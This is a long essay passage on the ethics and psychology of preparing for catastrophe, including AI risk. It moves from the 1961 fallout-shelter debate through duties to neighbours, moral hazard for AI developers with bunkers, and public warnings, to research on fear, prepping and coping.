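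Some shelter owners planned to keep other people out by force. Time's *Gun Thy Neighbor?* quoted a man from a Chicago suburb who meant to mount a machine gun at his hatch. Charles Davis, a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, had rifles to keep others out and tear gas to use on anyone who got in before him. Hugh Saussy, an Episcopal minister in Atlanta and one of several clergymen the magazine asked for their views, said that if someone else wanted the shelter, a strict Christian would get out and let him have it.

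L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics at Georgetown University, objected that this required people to love their neighbours more than themselves. McHugh (1961) argued in the Catholic magazine America that during an attack, a family's shelter is worth as much as life. It has space, food and medicine for a fixed number of people, and each extra person lowers everyone's chance of survival. The family has the first right to it, and that right means nothing if the father lets in so many people that they all die. He concluded that neighbours who try to break in are "unjust aggressors", and that the family may use whatever force will stop them.

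According to Christianity Today's *Churchmen Debate Ethics of Fallout Shelters*, McHugh allowed violence only as a last resort, during the assault itself, against an unjust attack and with no more force than necessary. He considered such defense a right and not a duty, and he praised single people who gave up their places. But he thought a family could use force to take back a shelter that others had reached first.

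Many religious leaders condemned him. The Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused him of "justifying murder", and the monk Thomas Merton replied with "The Shelter Ethic" in The Catholic Worker (1961). Angus Dun, the Episcopal Bishop of Washington, said in Time's *The Sheltered Life* that justice and mercy still apply "even in the final apocalypse". The editors of The Christian Century granted that people who shot their neighbours might survive, but asked who would want to live in the society they built afterwards (quoted in Futility Closet's *Shelter Morality*, 2019).

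Other clergymen took positions between Saussy's and McHugh's.

| Who | View |
|---|---|
| Earl Kalland, Baptist | A parent who gives a child's place to a stranger does wrong |
| Francis Filas, Jesuit | An owner may bar the door of a full shelter, but may use violence only if an intrusion would ruin it |
| Herschel Hobbs, Southern Baptist | Take in as many people as possible without endangering the family |
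| George Forell, Lutheran | Killing is a certain evil, and the survival it is meant to secure is uncertain |
| Paul Schilpp, Methodist | The wrong comes earlier, when people think they can protect themselves from all-out nuclear war |
| Billy Graham, evangelist | Build community shelters, so that nobody dies because they are poor |

McHugh's argument works only if the shelter is full. Forell's point makes that hard to know, since nobody at the hatch can be sure that a seventh person would use up the air. The shot, however, would certainly do harm. McHugh also treated the shelter's size as fixed, although the owner chose it months earlier and could have built a bigger one. "Unjust" is also a strange word for a frightened mother with a child. Catholic teaching going back to Thomas Aquinas holds that a person in extreme need may take what they need from someone else's surplus. A family with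 no surplus could still refuse her, but a family with a spare bunk would have a much weaker case for doing so.

Keane (2023) wonders whether McHugh was entirely serious, because the magazine guessed in a note about him that he would be the first to give up his own place. McHugh returned to the subject two months later without withdrawing the argument, so it needs an answer whether or not he was entirely serious.

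Keane also credits the essay, probably too generously, with ending the shelter business. The Berlin crisis was easing, and scientists had pointed out that a firestorm could turn a suburban shelter into an oven. An official who inspected 30 home shelters found that 27 fell below the minimum standard. Few people had built one anyway. By November, only 19 of the 3.5 million residents of Cook County, Illinois, had applied for a permit. The essay's moral argument may have had more effect on government policy. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked for Kennedy, later wrote that it made the president reconsider promoting backyard shelters, and the government turned to shelters in public buildings.

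### What does a household with supplies owe its neighbours?

Food is easier to share than a sealed room. If three neighbours join a household of four that has two weeks of food, the food lasts eight days, twice as long as Berlin's blackout. In most disruptions, the household would lose very little by sharing, so refusing would be hard to defend.

One objection is that some neighbours could have prepared and didn't bother. Carl Henry, the editor of Christianity Today, argued in 1961 that once churches had built shelters open to everybody, a Christian with a private shelter had no obligation to admit a neighbour who had neglected to build one. But his argument depends on those open shelters existing. It also doesn't apply to children, or to people who couldn't afford supplies or had nowhere to put them.

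A better objection is that one household can't feed a street. If 36 neighbours came, the same 56 days' worth of meals would last less than a day and a half. A reasonable rule is for the household to share what it can easily spare but keep what its own members need to survive, such as a diabetic son's medicine, however many people ask for it.

A bioshelter is closer to the 1961 case, because one infected guest could kill everyone in it. The people inside could still leave food and respirators outside the door if they had bought extra beforehand, which would cost very little compared with the shelter.

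Mutual-aid preparation, in which neighbours plan and store things together, removes much of the problem. Six households can share one camping stove and one water filter, and they know in advance who needs help on the stairs. People who have already contributed don't arrive as strangers asking for a favour. If those who can't pay offer their time or skills instead, nobody can fairly call them freeloaders.

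A group can still shut other people out. The farm-refuge developer J. C. Cole told the technology writer Douglas Rushkoff that a family could protect itself only as part of a group. Rushkoff's *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022) reports that a stake in Cole's project cost $3 million and that one of the two sites was secret. Cole worried less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby at the end of the drive, asking for food. He also wanted to spread locally owned farms so that fewer people would have to ask, but at the time he had found no investors.

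### Rushkoff's criticism of the rich

The five wealthy men who asked Rushkoff how to keep their guards loyal came from technology investing and hedge funds. One had nearly finished his bunker, and another had a dozen Navy SEALs ready to come to his compound on a signal. They considered putting locks on the food, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or replacing the guards with robots. They called the disaster "the event", whether it was a virus, a nuclear explosion or a computer hack.

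Rushkoff thinks men like these want to earn enough money to insulate themselves from the damage they do by earning it. He compares this to building a car that can outrun its own exhaust. He calls the attitude "The Mindset" and attributes it to Silicon Valley's rich in general.

Rushkoff is describing a private conversation that nobody can check, and five unnamed men are a small sample for judging a whole class. They weren't necessarily building AI, and he doesn't show that they caused any of the disasters they feared. A year later he told The Atlantic that he doubted many very rich preppers were really preparing for the end of the world. He thought they mostly wanted the fantasy of a self-sufficient island and used the apocalypse as an excuse. If he was right, they aren't relying on escape, and their bunkers can't explain much of how they do business.

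The weaker complaint about private preparation is that rich people can buy safety that others can't afford. They also buy better doctors and safer cars, and a bunker on private land usually takes nothing from the neighbours. The stronger complaint is against people who create a danger and then leave others to face it. If a factory owner poisons a river and drinks bottled water, he has done wrong by poisoning the river, and the bottled water matters mainly as evidence that he knew the river was unsafe.

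### Do bunkers make AI developers less careful?

Moral hazard means taking bigger risks because someone else will bear more of the harm. An AI developer with a refuge might therefore be too willing to release a dangerous system. The strength of this effect depends on how likely he thinks the refuge is to save him. Suppose he believes a release carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill him without a refuge. If the refuge would save him in only one in ten of those catastrophes, it cuts his own risk from 10% to 9%, which gives him little reason to take more risk. If it would save him in half of them, his risk falls to 5%.

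Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks no bunker would help against a superintelligence, so he would presumably say that private preparation barely reduces a person's risk. An AI developer who agrees with him has a strong selfish reason to be careful, because they would not expect a shelter to save them.

Ilya Sutskever's plan for a bunker is a harder case, because it might have protected his scientists from hostile governments while leaving the public unprotected. His remark also implied that OpenAI would release AGI despite the danger. Still, Sutskever later founded a company that says its only goal is safe superintelligence.

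Owning a shelter is poor evidence of how someone runs a company, because people build shelters for many reasons. James Norris, for example, has one and also campaigns for a halt to AI development. Nobody seems to have compared AI developers who have refuges with those who don't.

The 1961 debate over shelters is a distant parallel. Supporters said that a protected population would let America "get tough with the Russians" without fear of nuclear blackmail, so they expected protection to change behaviour and welcomed the change. Critics replied that the Soviet Union would just build more missiles. So few Americans built shelters that neither side could test its prediction.

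Even if the moral hazard is real, legal liability would be a more sensible remedy than confiscating bunkers. In *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?*, John Palfrey (2026) of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, wants companies and individuals to face civil and criminal liability when they have reason to know that a technology could cause harm. He hopes this would make them think twice. Executives could be fined or imprisoned whether or not they owned land in New Zealand.

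### Should the money go to prevention instead?

A family of four can buy one of Ulrik Horn's bioshelters for $39,000. If there is a 1% chance of a pandemic in which the shelter would raise each person's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, it saves 0.02 lives on average. That is about $2 million per life, which many people would consider good value. But the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its recommended charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about eight strangers. A parent who chose the shelter would be valuing each member of the family nearly 400 times as much as a stranger.

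Nobody has an equally solid figure for work to reduce AI risk. As an illustration, suppose $1 billion of such work lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. A $39,000 contribution would then save about 32 lives on average, counting only people alive today. The work might also achieve nothing, or make things worse. OpenAI began as an attempt to develop AI safely, and many people who worry about AI now think it sped up the AI race.

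The Atlantic concludes from Yudkowsky's position that the best way to prepare for an AI doomsday is to fight the technology's further development. But an individual has almost no self-interested reason to do this, so people who give to prevention have to do it for everyone else's sake. On the same illustrative numbers, a $39,000 donation would cut the donor's own risk by about four in a billion, which is worth four cents at $10 million per life.

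Most moral traditions allow parents to put their own children first, and many require it. Children depend on their parents in a way they don't depend on strangers, and if all parents looked after their own, most children would be looked after. This is a good justification for storing water, medicine and a few weeks of food. It is a weaker justification for the $39,000 shelter, because a duty to one's family doesn't cancel all duties to other people.

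Preppers can fairly reply that the criticism applies to everyone. Few people who bought a $7,000 generator in November 2026 would otherwise have given the money to AI safety research. They would more likely have spent it on a holiday or a new kitchen, and people rarely ask families to justify that kind of spending against the lives the money could have saved. Some people also both prepare and donate. "Henry", for example, has plans for a bioshelter and gives to AI safety charities.

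Much of what an ordinary person can do to help prevent a catastrophe takes little time or money, so it doesn't compete with storing food. Writing to a politician, for example, takes an evening. But a household with a full cupboard might feel safe and stop caring about policy. Critics had a similar fear in 1961, when the physicist James Van Allen warned that optimistic articles about shelters gave people a false sense of security. There seems to be no evidence about whether people who store food for fear of AI become less politically active.

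### Should worried people tell others?

Several people in the AI industry, including Evan Hubinger, said publicly in autumn 2026 how frightened they were. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Many people were suspicious of the warnings. Palfrey found it strange that the people giving them worked for the companies building the technology. When another executive joined in, he suspected the aim was to show that their company's AI was as advanced as everybody else's. A year earlier, Raconteur's opinion article *AI panic is a business model* had gone further and called fearmongering part of how AI companies keep attracting investors' money. The article also dismissed the models as machines that only guess the next word, which is a poor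 reason for calm now that such models have helped attackers break into organisations.

The commercial motive is plausible for some executives. It doesn't fit the Anthropic researcher who resigned, or Hubinger's admission that his field has no plan for superintelligence, which is unlikely to help his employer's business. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

The main argument for speaking openly is that people can't vote about a risk, or plan for it, if the experts keep quiet. Silence doesn't keep people calm, either. Yotam Ophir, who studies communication at the University at Buffalo, told the news agency AFP that when people lack information, they fill the gap with their own explanations. HotNews.ro's *Teoriile despre o criză mondială iminentă au declanșat un val de cumpărături*, which carries his comments, describes this happening in November, when internet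 users on three continents took the official advice to store supplies as a sign that a world war was coming.

Warnings can do harm even when the danger is real. After Kennedy's 1961 speech, companies sold useless "antiradiation pills" and a $21.95 fallout suit that gave no more protection than a raincoat. Officials and scientists made things worse by being too reassuring. Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, claimed that 90 to 95% of the population could survive an attack if they had shelters. He said he had built his own for $30, but a brush fire partly destroyed it.

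A responsible warning should therefore give people what they need to act on it: the outcome, the period, how far other experts disagree, and what they can usefully do. Anyone warning of extinction should say plainly that supplies won't help. Nikola Jurkovic did part of this in his Thanksgiving letter, which described several dangers and recommended modest supplies. But he also made a frightening forecast about one year, and if 2027 passes quietly he should say publicly that he was wrong.

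Honesty doesn't require people to volunteer their estimate of the risk to friends or family. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of doom needn't bring it up at every family dinner, or at all with an eight-year-old. But he shouldn't deny it when his sister asks, especially if she is deciding whether to have a child. He should also tell her how he arrived at the figure and that most experts give much lower ones, because she may trust him more than his evidence justifies.

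### Does advice to prepare let governments and companies off?

When Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, suggested having a second bank account, he said that "each of us has to take a degree of responsibility". The head of Britain's financial regulator had given similar advice. ITPro reports the complaint that many people struggle to keep enough money in one account. Neena Sharma, who works for the cybersecurity company Filigran, found it funny that the world was betting trillions on AI while telling citizens to go back to cash.

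American politicians made a broader version of the complaint in October, after Axios reported that AI executives were planning for a catastrophic event and the public revolt that might follow. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Ravi Mangla of the Working Families Party said that if companies were planning for a catastrophe, the government should be regulating them to prevent one.

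Polls suggest that many Americans would agree. In a June survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 63% said they would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated. That question offered no moderate option, so the nearly 80% who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation are a better guide to public opinion.

Advice to households doesn't have to replace regulation. A torch is useful in a storm that no law could prevent, and a company that plans for disaster may respond better when one comes. Narayan's suggestion is less of an excuse for inaction because British regulators have, since March 2025, required banks to be able to restore important services within set limits. The complaint that household advice replaces regulation is fairer about AI companies, which earn money from a technology that increases the risk while households that never asked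 for it buy the batteries. Palfrey makes this point himself, though he has also bought a battery pack.

Some households also lack the money or space to prepare. Refilling bottles with tap water costs almost nothing, but not everyone has £200 to spare, and a family of five in two rooms has nowhere to put a fortnight's food. Governments can provide some protection collectively, as Graham wanted. Finland requires large new buildings to include a civil defence shelter, and it has shelter places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people.

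In a blackout, something much simpler would do, such as a school hall with a generator, where people can get warm, charge their phones and keep insulin cold. A $7,000 generator shared by 200 people costs $35 per person. In a pandemic, gathering in the hall would spread the infection, so a government that wanted to protect poorer households would have to stockpile respirators and food and deliver them to their homes.

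## What does living with a high risk estimate do to people?

Expecting a catastrophe, preparing for one and making sacrifices because of it can each affect a person's mental health, and they don't always go together. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone and sees no point in a bunker, while many people who stockpile supplies rarely think about AI. Psychologists have studied fear and preparation, though seldom in connection with AI. Most of what we know about the sacrifices comes from a few people who talked to journalists.

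### Does fear of a catastrophe make people ill?

Many people are uneasy about AI, but few researchers have measured whether the unease harms them. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 *Stress in America* survey of more than 3,000 adults, 57% said the rise of AI was a significant source of stress, up from 49% the year before. That answer doesn't distinguish fear of losing a job from fear of extinction. A widely used AI anxiety questionnaire has a similar problem. Its 21 items cover learning to use AI, losing work to it, other people misusing it and finding humanlike robots frightening, so a person can score high without worrying about an AI catastrophe.

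In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom were shown headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Those participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as misinformation, which still worried people more. The researchers measured opinions, but not sleep or depression in the months afterwards.

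Some people who expect the end of the world still want to prevent it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of how such beliefs relate to people's responses to dangers including climate change and AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces controlled the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. Earlier researchers had suggested that believers think less far ahead and care less about the future, but UCI School of Social Ecology reports that the new results were more varied than that. This study was also about attitudes, and it provides little evidence about mental health.

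There is better evidence about fear of nuclear war, because a Finnish team surveyed the same people twice, years apart. Just before the Gulf War of January 1991, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues asked pupils at ten high schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks (*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, 2004). In 1995 they sent the pupils a questionnaire about strain, low mood, sleeplessness and similar problems, and treated a score of five or more as a sign of a common mental disorder. They analysed 626 people, excluding those who had used mental health services by 1991.

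| Fear of nuclear war at the start | People | High score in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a high score were twice as great, which isn't quite the same as twice the risk. The unadjusted percentages, 42% and 24%, differ by a factor of about 1.7. The result for the middle group could easily have been due to chance.

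The fear came years before the symptoms, but it may not have caused them. An anxious 16-year-old might worry about nuclear war because she worries about everything, and be unwell at 21 for the same reason. The Finnish team tried to allow for this by measuring anxiety as a lasting trait, along with self-esteem, life events and other factors. Anxious temperament was a stronger predictor than fear of war. The most anxious group had about 4.5 times the odds of a high score as the least anxious group.

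Fear of war still predicted later trouble after the adjustment, which is some evidence that the fear itself matters. But a questionnaire measures temperament only roughly, so adjusting for the answers removes only part of temperament's effect. The team also didn't measure mental illness in the family, which could make a teenager both more fearful and more likely to fall ill. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear might help cause illness or might just be a sign that someone is already vulnerable to it. In both cases, a teenager who is afraid every week deserves some attention.

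Surveys taken at a single moment are weaker evidence. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) reports a survey of 3,091 adults in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Probable depression was more common among those who feared nuclear war more (odds ratio 1.22), and the link with fear of conventional war was almost the same (1.25). Depression can make any danger look worse, so it may have contributed to the fear. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports similar links to depression and anxiety among Czech university students, nearly a quarter of whom had started preparing for a nuclear accident, for example by looking for the nearest shelter.

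No one seems to have tracked people who fear AI over time, as the Finnish study did with teenagers. Research on the fear of nuclear war makes it plausible that frequent fear of extinction does some people lasting harm, but most of the Finns who had feared war every week did not have a high score five years later.

### Who prepares, and does it calm them?

Preppers have a reputation for paranoia, and some research seems to support it. For *On Post-apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs* (2019), Adam Fetterman and colleagues developed a questionnaire on prepping beliefs and used it in seven studies with 1,034 people. High scorers tended to be less agreeable and less humble, and more cynical, paranoid, conservative and inclined to believe in conspiracies. They were also more comfortable with some groups dominating others.

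The questionnaire measured beliefs, however, so someone could score fairly high without storing any food. Some of its questions are about whether people would turn on one another after a collapse, so it is unsurprising that cynics agreed. In *A conversation with Adam Fetterman*, from the European Journal of Personality, Fetterman says that belief in the need to prepare rose just after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. He couldn't test what causes such beliefs, and thought they were "probably often harmless" and perhaps even rational.

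For *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns* (2018), Michael Mills interviewed 39 preppers in 18 American states in 2014, typically staying with a family for three or four days and joining in with jobs such as butchering livestock. They mostly expected any disaster to be temporary and weren't sure that one would come. Most had no more than a few months' supplies, kept in a garage or spare room, and only one married couple had a bunker. Ten compared their supplies to an insurance policy.

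The news added to their worries. Of the 39, 32 brought up Ebola or the Islamic State group, the two biggest disaster stories of that year, without being asked about either. Ebola infected four patients in the United States. Gloria, in Florida, told Mills she feared an Islamic State attack on American soil, and cable news was covering the same subject on her television when he arrived.

Other writers describe preppers differently. *The prepper movement*, by the Swiss design museum mudac, says they are convinced that collapse is inevitable. *Preparedness Behavior and the Apocalypse* found in a survey from early 2021 that people with apocalyptic beliefs had prepared considerably more. This finding is consistent with Mills's interviews if people who expect the apocalypse are keen preppers but make up only a small share of all preppers. His interviewees volunteered through appeals on prepping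 websites, and some may have wanted to show a visiting academic how reasonable they were.

Anxiety explains little of the difference between people who prepare and people who don't. In *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Smith and Thomas (2021) surveyed 384 people, mostly psychology students and mostly in Australia, between April and August 2020. The correlation between anxiety and general prepping behaviour was 0.15, which means anxiety accounts for about 2% of the variation in prepping. Obsessive-compulsive symptoms and dislike of uncertainty had slightly stronger correlations, at 0.19 each, and depression had no clear link. Several of the participants' reasons for prepping were unrelated to the virus, and the events they listed as fears included job losses from automation.

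Many preppers say that preparing makes them feel better. Monique Imroth, who lives with the threat of wildfire in San Diego County, told WXXI News that people prepare "so you don't suffer from the panic or the anxiety". Laura Adams, an analyst at the comparison site Finder, told Marketplace in 2024 that prepping calms a lot of people, though her firm's survey was about spending. Preparing probably helps because it gives people a sense of control. Someone who can't make the power grid safer can still store water and see the result.

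People in Istanbul described something similar after the earthquakes of February 2023, which killed tens of thousands of people hundreds of miles away. Kırcova, Sağlam and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of PTSD symptoms on post-disaster consumption*, surveyed 350 adults there and interviewed another 24 in depth. Interviewees said basic supplies and backups gave them back some control, and some treated them as "emotional insurance". Istanbul has a serious earthquake risk of its own, so they were also buying things they might need.

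The relief can become a problem if someone learns to buy something every time they feel afraid. A man reads a frightening post about AI, orders a water filter and feels calmer. The next post frightens him again, so he orders a better filter. Because he buys something each time, he never discovers that the fear would have faded in an hour anyway. Smith and Thomas suggest that prepping might work this way, but they didn't test it.

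In a 2011 American experiment on fear of illness, Olatunji and colleagues asked half of about 60 students to take a long list of precautions every day for a week, such as cleaning their hands often. By the end, those students were more anxious about their health than the others, although nothing had made them less safe. The same could happen to someone who checks the news and counts their tinned food each evening. People who buy two weeks of food and then forget about it probably face much less risk of this, because they aren't repeatedly reminding themselves of the danger.

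Some people may gain confidence by imagining disaster in a safe setting. For *Pandemic practice* (2020), Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues asked 310 Americans in April 2020 about their taste in films and how they were coping with COVID-19. Fans of zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films reported being better prepared and less distressed, even after adjustment for age, sex, income, personality and liking films in general. Scrivner and colleagues think such films let viewers practise handling fear.

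The links were weak, and people who enjoy being scared may just be harder to upset. Participants also rated their own preparedness. A zombie film is over in two hours, unlike the fear of someone who believes AI will kill her children, so the study doesn't suggest that dwelling on a real p(doom) is good practice.

### What people have given up

The accounts in this part are from individuals, several of them in one Californian social circle, so they show what can happen but not how often. Most come from Rob Price's interviews.

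Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI in the United States, told Price that AI contributed to her divorce. Her husband, Ronny Fernandez, was also worried about AI, but they disagreed about what to do. She wanted to organise the public against companies such as OpenAI, and he thought that shaming people and treating the companies as political enemies would probably backfire. Elmore felt she couldn't have continued her work if they had stayed together. Fernandez wrote to Price that the disagreement had caused resentment on both sides and eventually helped end the marriage.

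Elmore also said that they had many other problems and that perhaps she shouldn't have married him, so it would be wrong to say that AI ended the marriage. But their account is a warning for couples who assume that agreeing about the danger is enough. Two people who both believe in a 50% risk can still quarrel over how many evenings to spend on it, or whether a friend at an AI company is welcome at dinner.

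"Henry", the researcher with the bioshelter, avoided such quarrels by giving up dating to concentrate on his work. He told Price that many people would look back on the next two years as a time when they could have made a difference, and wonder why they hadn't left their jobs to do so. That belief is hard to live with, because it makes a free evening look like a failure. He may still find living this way satisfying. Elmore said that her strong moral conviction had put her priorities in order and that she liked living that way.

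Henry asked Price not to use his real name because preppers face stigma, and he expected to look especially foolish if humanity turned out fine. Teri Brown, who stores food and water near Denver, told WXXI News that she rarely mentions it because it makes her look "a little bit like a tinfoil hat person". Clint, a New Mexico prepper whom Mills interviewed, asked whether Mills thought Clint was paranoid or crazy. European preppers also know people ridicule them, according to Trinity College Dublin's *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster*, though many of them worry mainly about ordinary things like power cuts and lost pensions.

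People who fear theft have a practical reason to keep their supplies secret, but secrecy also prevents friends from pointing out that a plan is too expensive and neighbours from sharing supplies. It is worse within a marriage, where someone who discovers that a partner has spent $39,000 on a shelter may care more about the lie than the money.

Expecting a short future can also seem to justify taking risks. Aella, a sex researcher and sex worker with a large online following, told Price her belief was in some ways a relief. She was gradually spending her savings and exercising less. She had tried hard drugs she would otherwise have avoided, and was taking more sleeping pills despite worrying that they might cause dementia. She also said she could only look at the danger out of the corner of her eye, because she couldn't take it all in at once.

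Her reasoning supports reckless living more strongly when the harm is distant. If there is a 50% chance of extinction in every decade, a harm that arrives in 30 years, as dementia might, matters about an eighth as much as it otherwise would. But whatever one thinks of AI, an overdose can kill someone tonight, and dependence or debt can spoil the years that the person is trying to enjoy.

Optimism about AI can lead people to behave in the same way. Huxiu, a Chinese website that published a translation of Price's article in October 2026, introduces it with a story that young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer within a few years. The site gives no source, so the story may be gossip.

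Other people have made less drastic changes to their lives. Vishal Maini, a venture capitalist, told Price that a bit of a "bucket list" attitude was reasonable, and that he wanted people to prioritize time with one another over increasingly absorbing digital entertainment. He would probably not regret that even if AI turned out to be harmless.

Burnout is harder to document, because exhausted people seldom seek out reporters. Elliot Callender, the protest organiser who accepts more risk at crossings, demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month and told Marketplace that he would spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone. He didn't say he was burned out, but work with no end point and everyone's life at stake leaves no obvious time to rest. Chen and Gorski interviewed 22 American human rights and social justice activists who had burned out, and reported in 2015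 that many felt guilty about looking after themselves because their movements admired self-sacrifice.

### What happens when the date passes?

People who have given up a lot for a prediction may find it hard to admit that it was wrong. The classic account is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. Martin said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful, but neither the flood nor the saucers came.

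According to the book, the most committed believers then became more convinced and began seeking converts. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts or with one's own behaviour. Someone who has left a job for the prophecy can reduce the discomfort by admitting a serious mistake, which is painful, or by explaining the failure away. Persuading other people to join then makes the belief feel more secure.

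Thomas Kelly disputed nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using papers of Festinger's that had only recently become available to researchers. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and he argues that it soon broke up and largely abandoned its beliefs. The observers had also interfered with the group. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the events at the climax of the story. Kelly concludes that Festinger and his co-authors knew their main claims were false.

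Even on a more generous reading, such heavy interference means the book can't show how believers behave when left alone. But Kelly's account of people giving up may be a little too simple. Martin gave up the flood prediction but kept the beliefs behind it, and went on claiming contact with higher beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra.

In 1962, Hardyck and Braden described another group that had not behaved as the book predicted. More than 100 members of a Pentecostal church had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. When they came out, they kept their faith and said God had been testing them, but they did not try to win converts. After the American preacher William Miller's prediction of Christ's return failed in October 1844, many of his followers left, while some of the rest founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

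Laboratory research on dissonance is also less solid than it once looked. In 2024, Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had repeated a standard experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinion. The students' opinions shifted towards what they had written, but they shifted about as much when the students had little choice about writing it, which the theory doesn't predict.

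It is still plausible that some people explain away a failed prediction, and that friends who share the belief make this easier. But there is no good reason to expect most believers to become more fervent.

AI forecasts also differ from prophecies because most forecasters give a probability. Someone who said there was a 50% chance of doom by 2035 won't be proved wrong if people are alive in 2036, but should become less confident. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, one giving an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2035 and the other 2%. If nothing happens by then, her confidence in the more alarming theory should fall from 50% to about 17%.

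A forecaster who expected a crisis in 2027 may honestly push the date back to 2030 because AI has improved more slowly than he thought. It is fair to ask whether he would have brought the date forward if AI had improved faster. An old forecast is much harder to remember accurately after selling a house because of it, so anyone making a large sacrifice could first write down what they expect to see by a certain year and give a copy to a friend who disagrees.

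### What helps people live with the fear?

No one seems to have run a trial of any treatment for fear of AI. The best evidence comes from trials with people who had other fears, and some sensible advice has not been tested in a trial.

| Method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Many randomised trials for anxiety disorders, and some for fear of a real danger |
| Less time on social media | Randomised trials with small benefits; little on news alone |
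| Exercise | Many randomised trials for depression and anxiety |
| Company | Mostly correlations |
| A fixed budget for preparing | No trials |
| Plans that suit a long or a short future | No trials |

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Carpenter and colleagues (2018) pooled 41 placebo-controlled trials of CBT for anxiety and related disorders, with 2,843 patients in total, and found a moderate benefit.

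CBT might help people who fear AI, even though their fear may not be exaggerated, because therapists also treat fear of things that could well happen. In a Dutch trial published in 2017, van de Wal and colleagues studied 88 cancer survivors who were very afraid that the disease would return, and offered CBT to some of them. Fear fell more in this group than among those who received the usual care, although the therapy did not change the chance of a relapse.

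A therapist treating fear of AI wouldn't need to decide whether the patient's p(doom) is correct. The therapist and patient might begin by listing what sets off the worry and what the patient does next, such as reading forums until two in the morning. Then they would separate problems with a possible next step, such as having no water stored at home, from those without one. If the patient lies awake worrying that a superintelligence might not care about us, there is nothing to do about it at bedtime, so the patient might put the worry off to a fixed 20 minutes the following afternoon. They would also test the patient's predictions, for instance by having the patient not check the news for three days and see whether anything bad follows.

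Some evidence supports limiting news. In a trial before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott and colleagues paid some of about 2,700 Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those users became slightly happier but knew less about the news. Kırcova's interviewees in Istanbul said that watching earthquake coverage without limits made them more anxious and that choosing it carefully helped. The survey supports limiting coverage less clearly, because on average trauma symptoms were less strongly linked to wellbeing and spending among people who felt more pressure from the coverage.

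People who work on AI safety can't avoid the subject, but even they don't need to read about it in bed. For most other people, Benjamin Todd's suggestion of weekly reading would be plenty. Official emergency alerts can stay on, since they are rare and include instructions.

No trial has tested a fixed budget for preparation, but the approach fits what psychologists know about checking. The household writes a list, sets a sum and a finishing date, and then checks its supplies perhaps twice a year. Between checks, it doesn't buy anything in response to a frightening headline unless the headline reports one of the triggers it chose in advance. Agreeing on the budget beforehand also helps a couple avoid arguing over each new purchase.

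Company probably helps, though the research is mostly correlational. *Resilience and Mental Health in the Polish Population during the COVID-19 Lockdown* cites findings that people coped better if they had more support from friends and family, exercised more, slept better and spent more time outdoors, but people who are already well find all of those easier. Dony Christie, who organised the San Francisco picnic, told Marketplace that he saw himself as "a night watchman" and wanted to help people find "a skillful fear". An afternoon with others who understand can relieve the loneliness of holding a belief that most people find odd. But friends who talk about nothing else can also keep one another frightened, so it is wise to keep some friends who prefer to talk about other things.

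Several of the people Price interviewed mentioned C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the atomic bomb. Lewis thought that if the bomb was coming, people should be doing sensible and human things when it arrived, such as working, bathing the children or playing darts with friends. Plans like these are good whether the world has five years left or fifty, and so are learning to cook, seeing more of one's parents and taking up a sport. Emptying a pension to pay for a year of parties makes sense only if the world ends when expected.

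People need professional help when fear takes over their ordinary life. Doctors usually consider a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder when someone has worried on most days for six months, can't control the worry, and is sleeping badly, constantly tense or unable to concentrate. People needn't wait that long if they can't work, have panic attacks, keep buying supplies they can't afford or rely on alcohol or drugs to get through the evening. A patient who fears that a doctor will laugh at the subject can start with a symptom, such as not having slept properly for a month.

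Someone who is thinking about suicide, or who feels that nothing they do to themselves matters because everyone will die anyway, should get help the same day. In the United States they can call or text 988, and in Britain they can call Samaritans on 116 123. If they are in immediate danger, they or anyone with them should call the emergency services. A person who becomes convinced that an AI is watching them or sending them secret messages also needs to see a doctor quickly, because these beliefs can be signs of psychosis, which is treatable.
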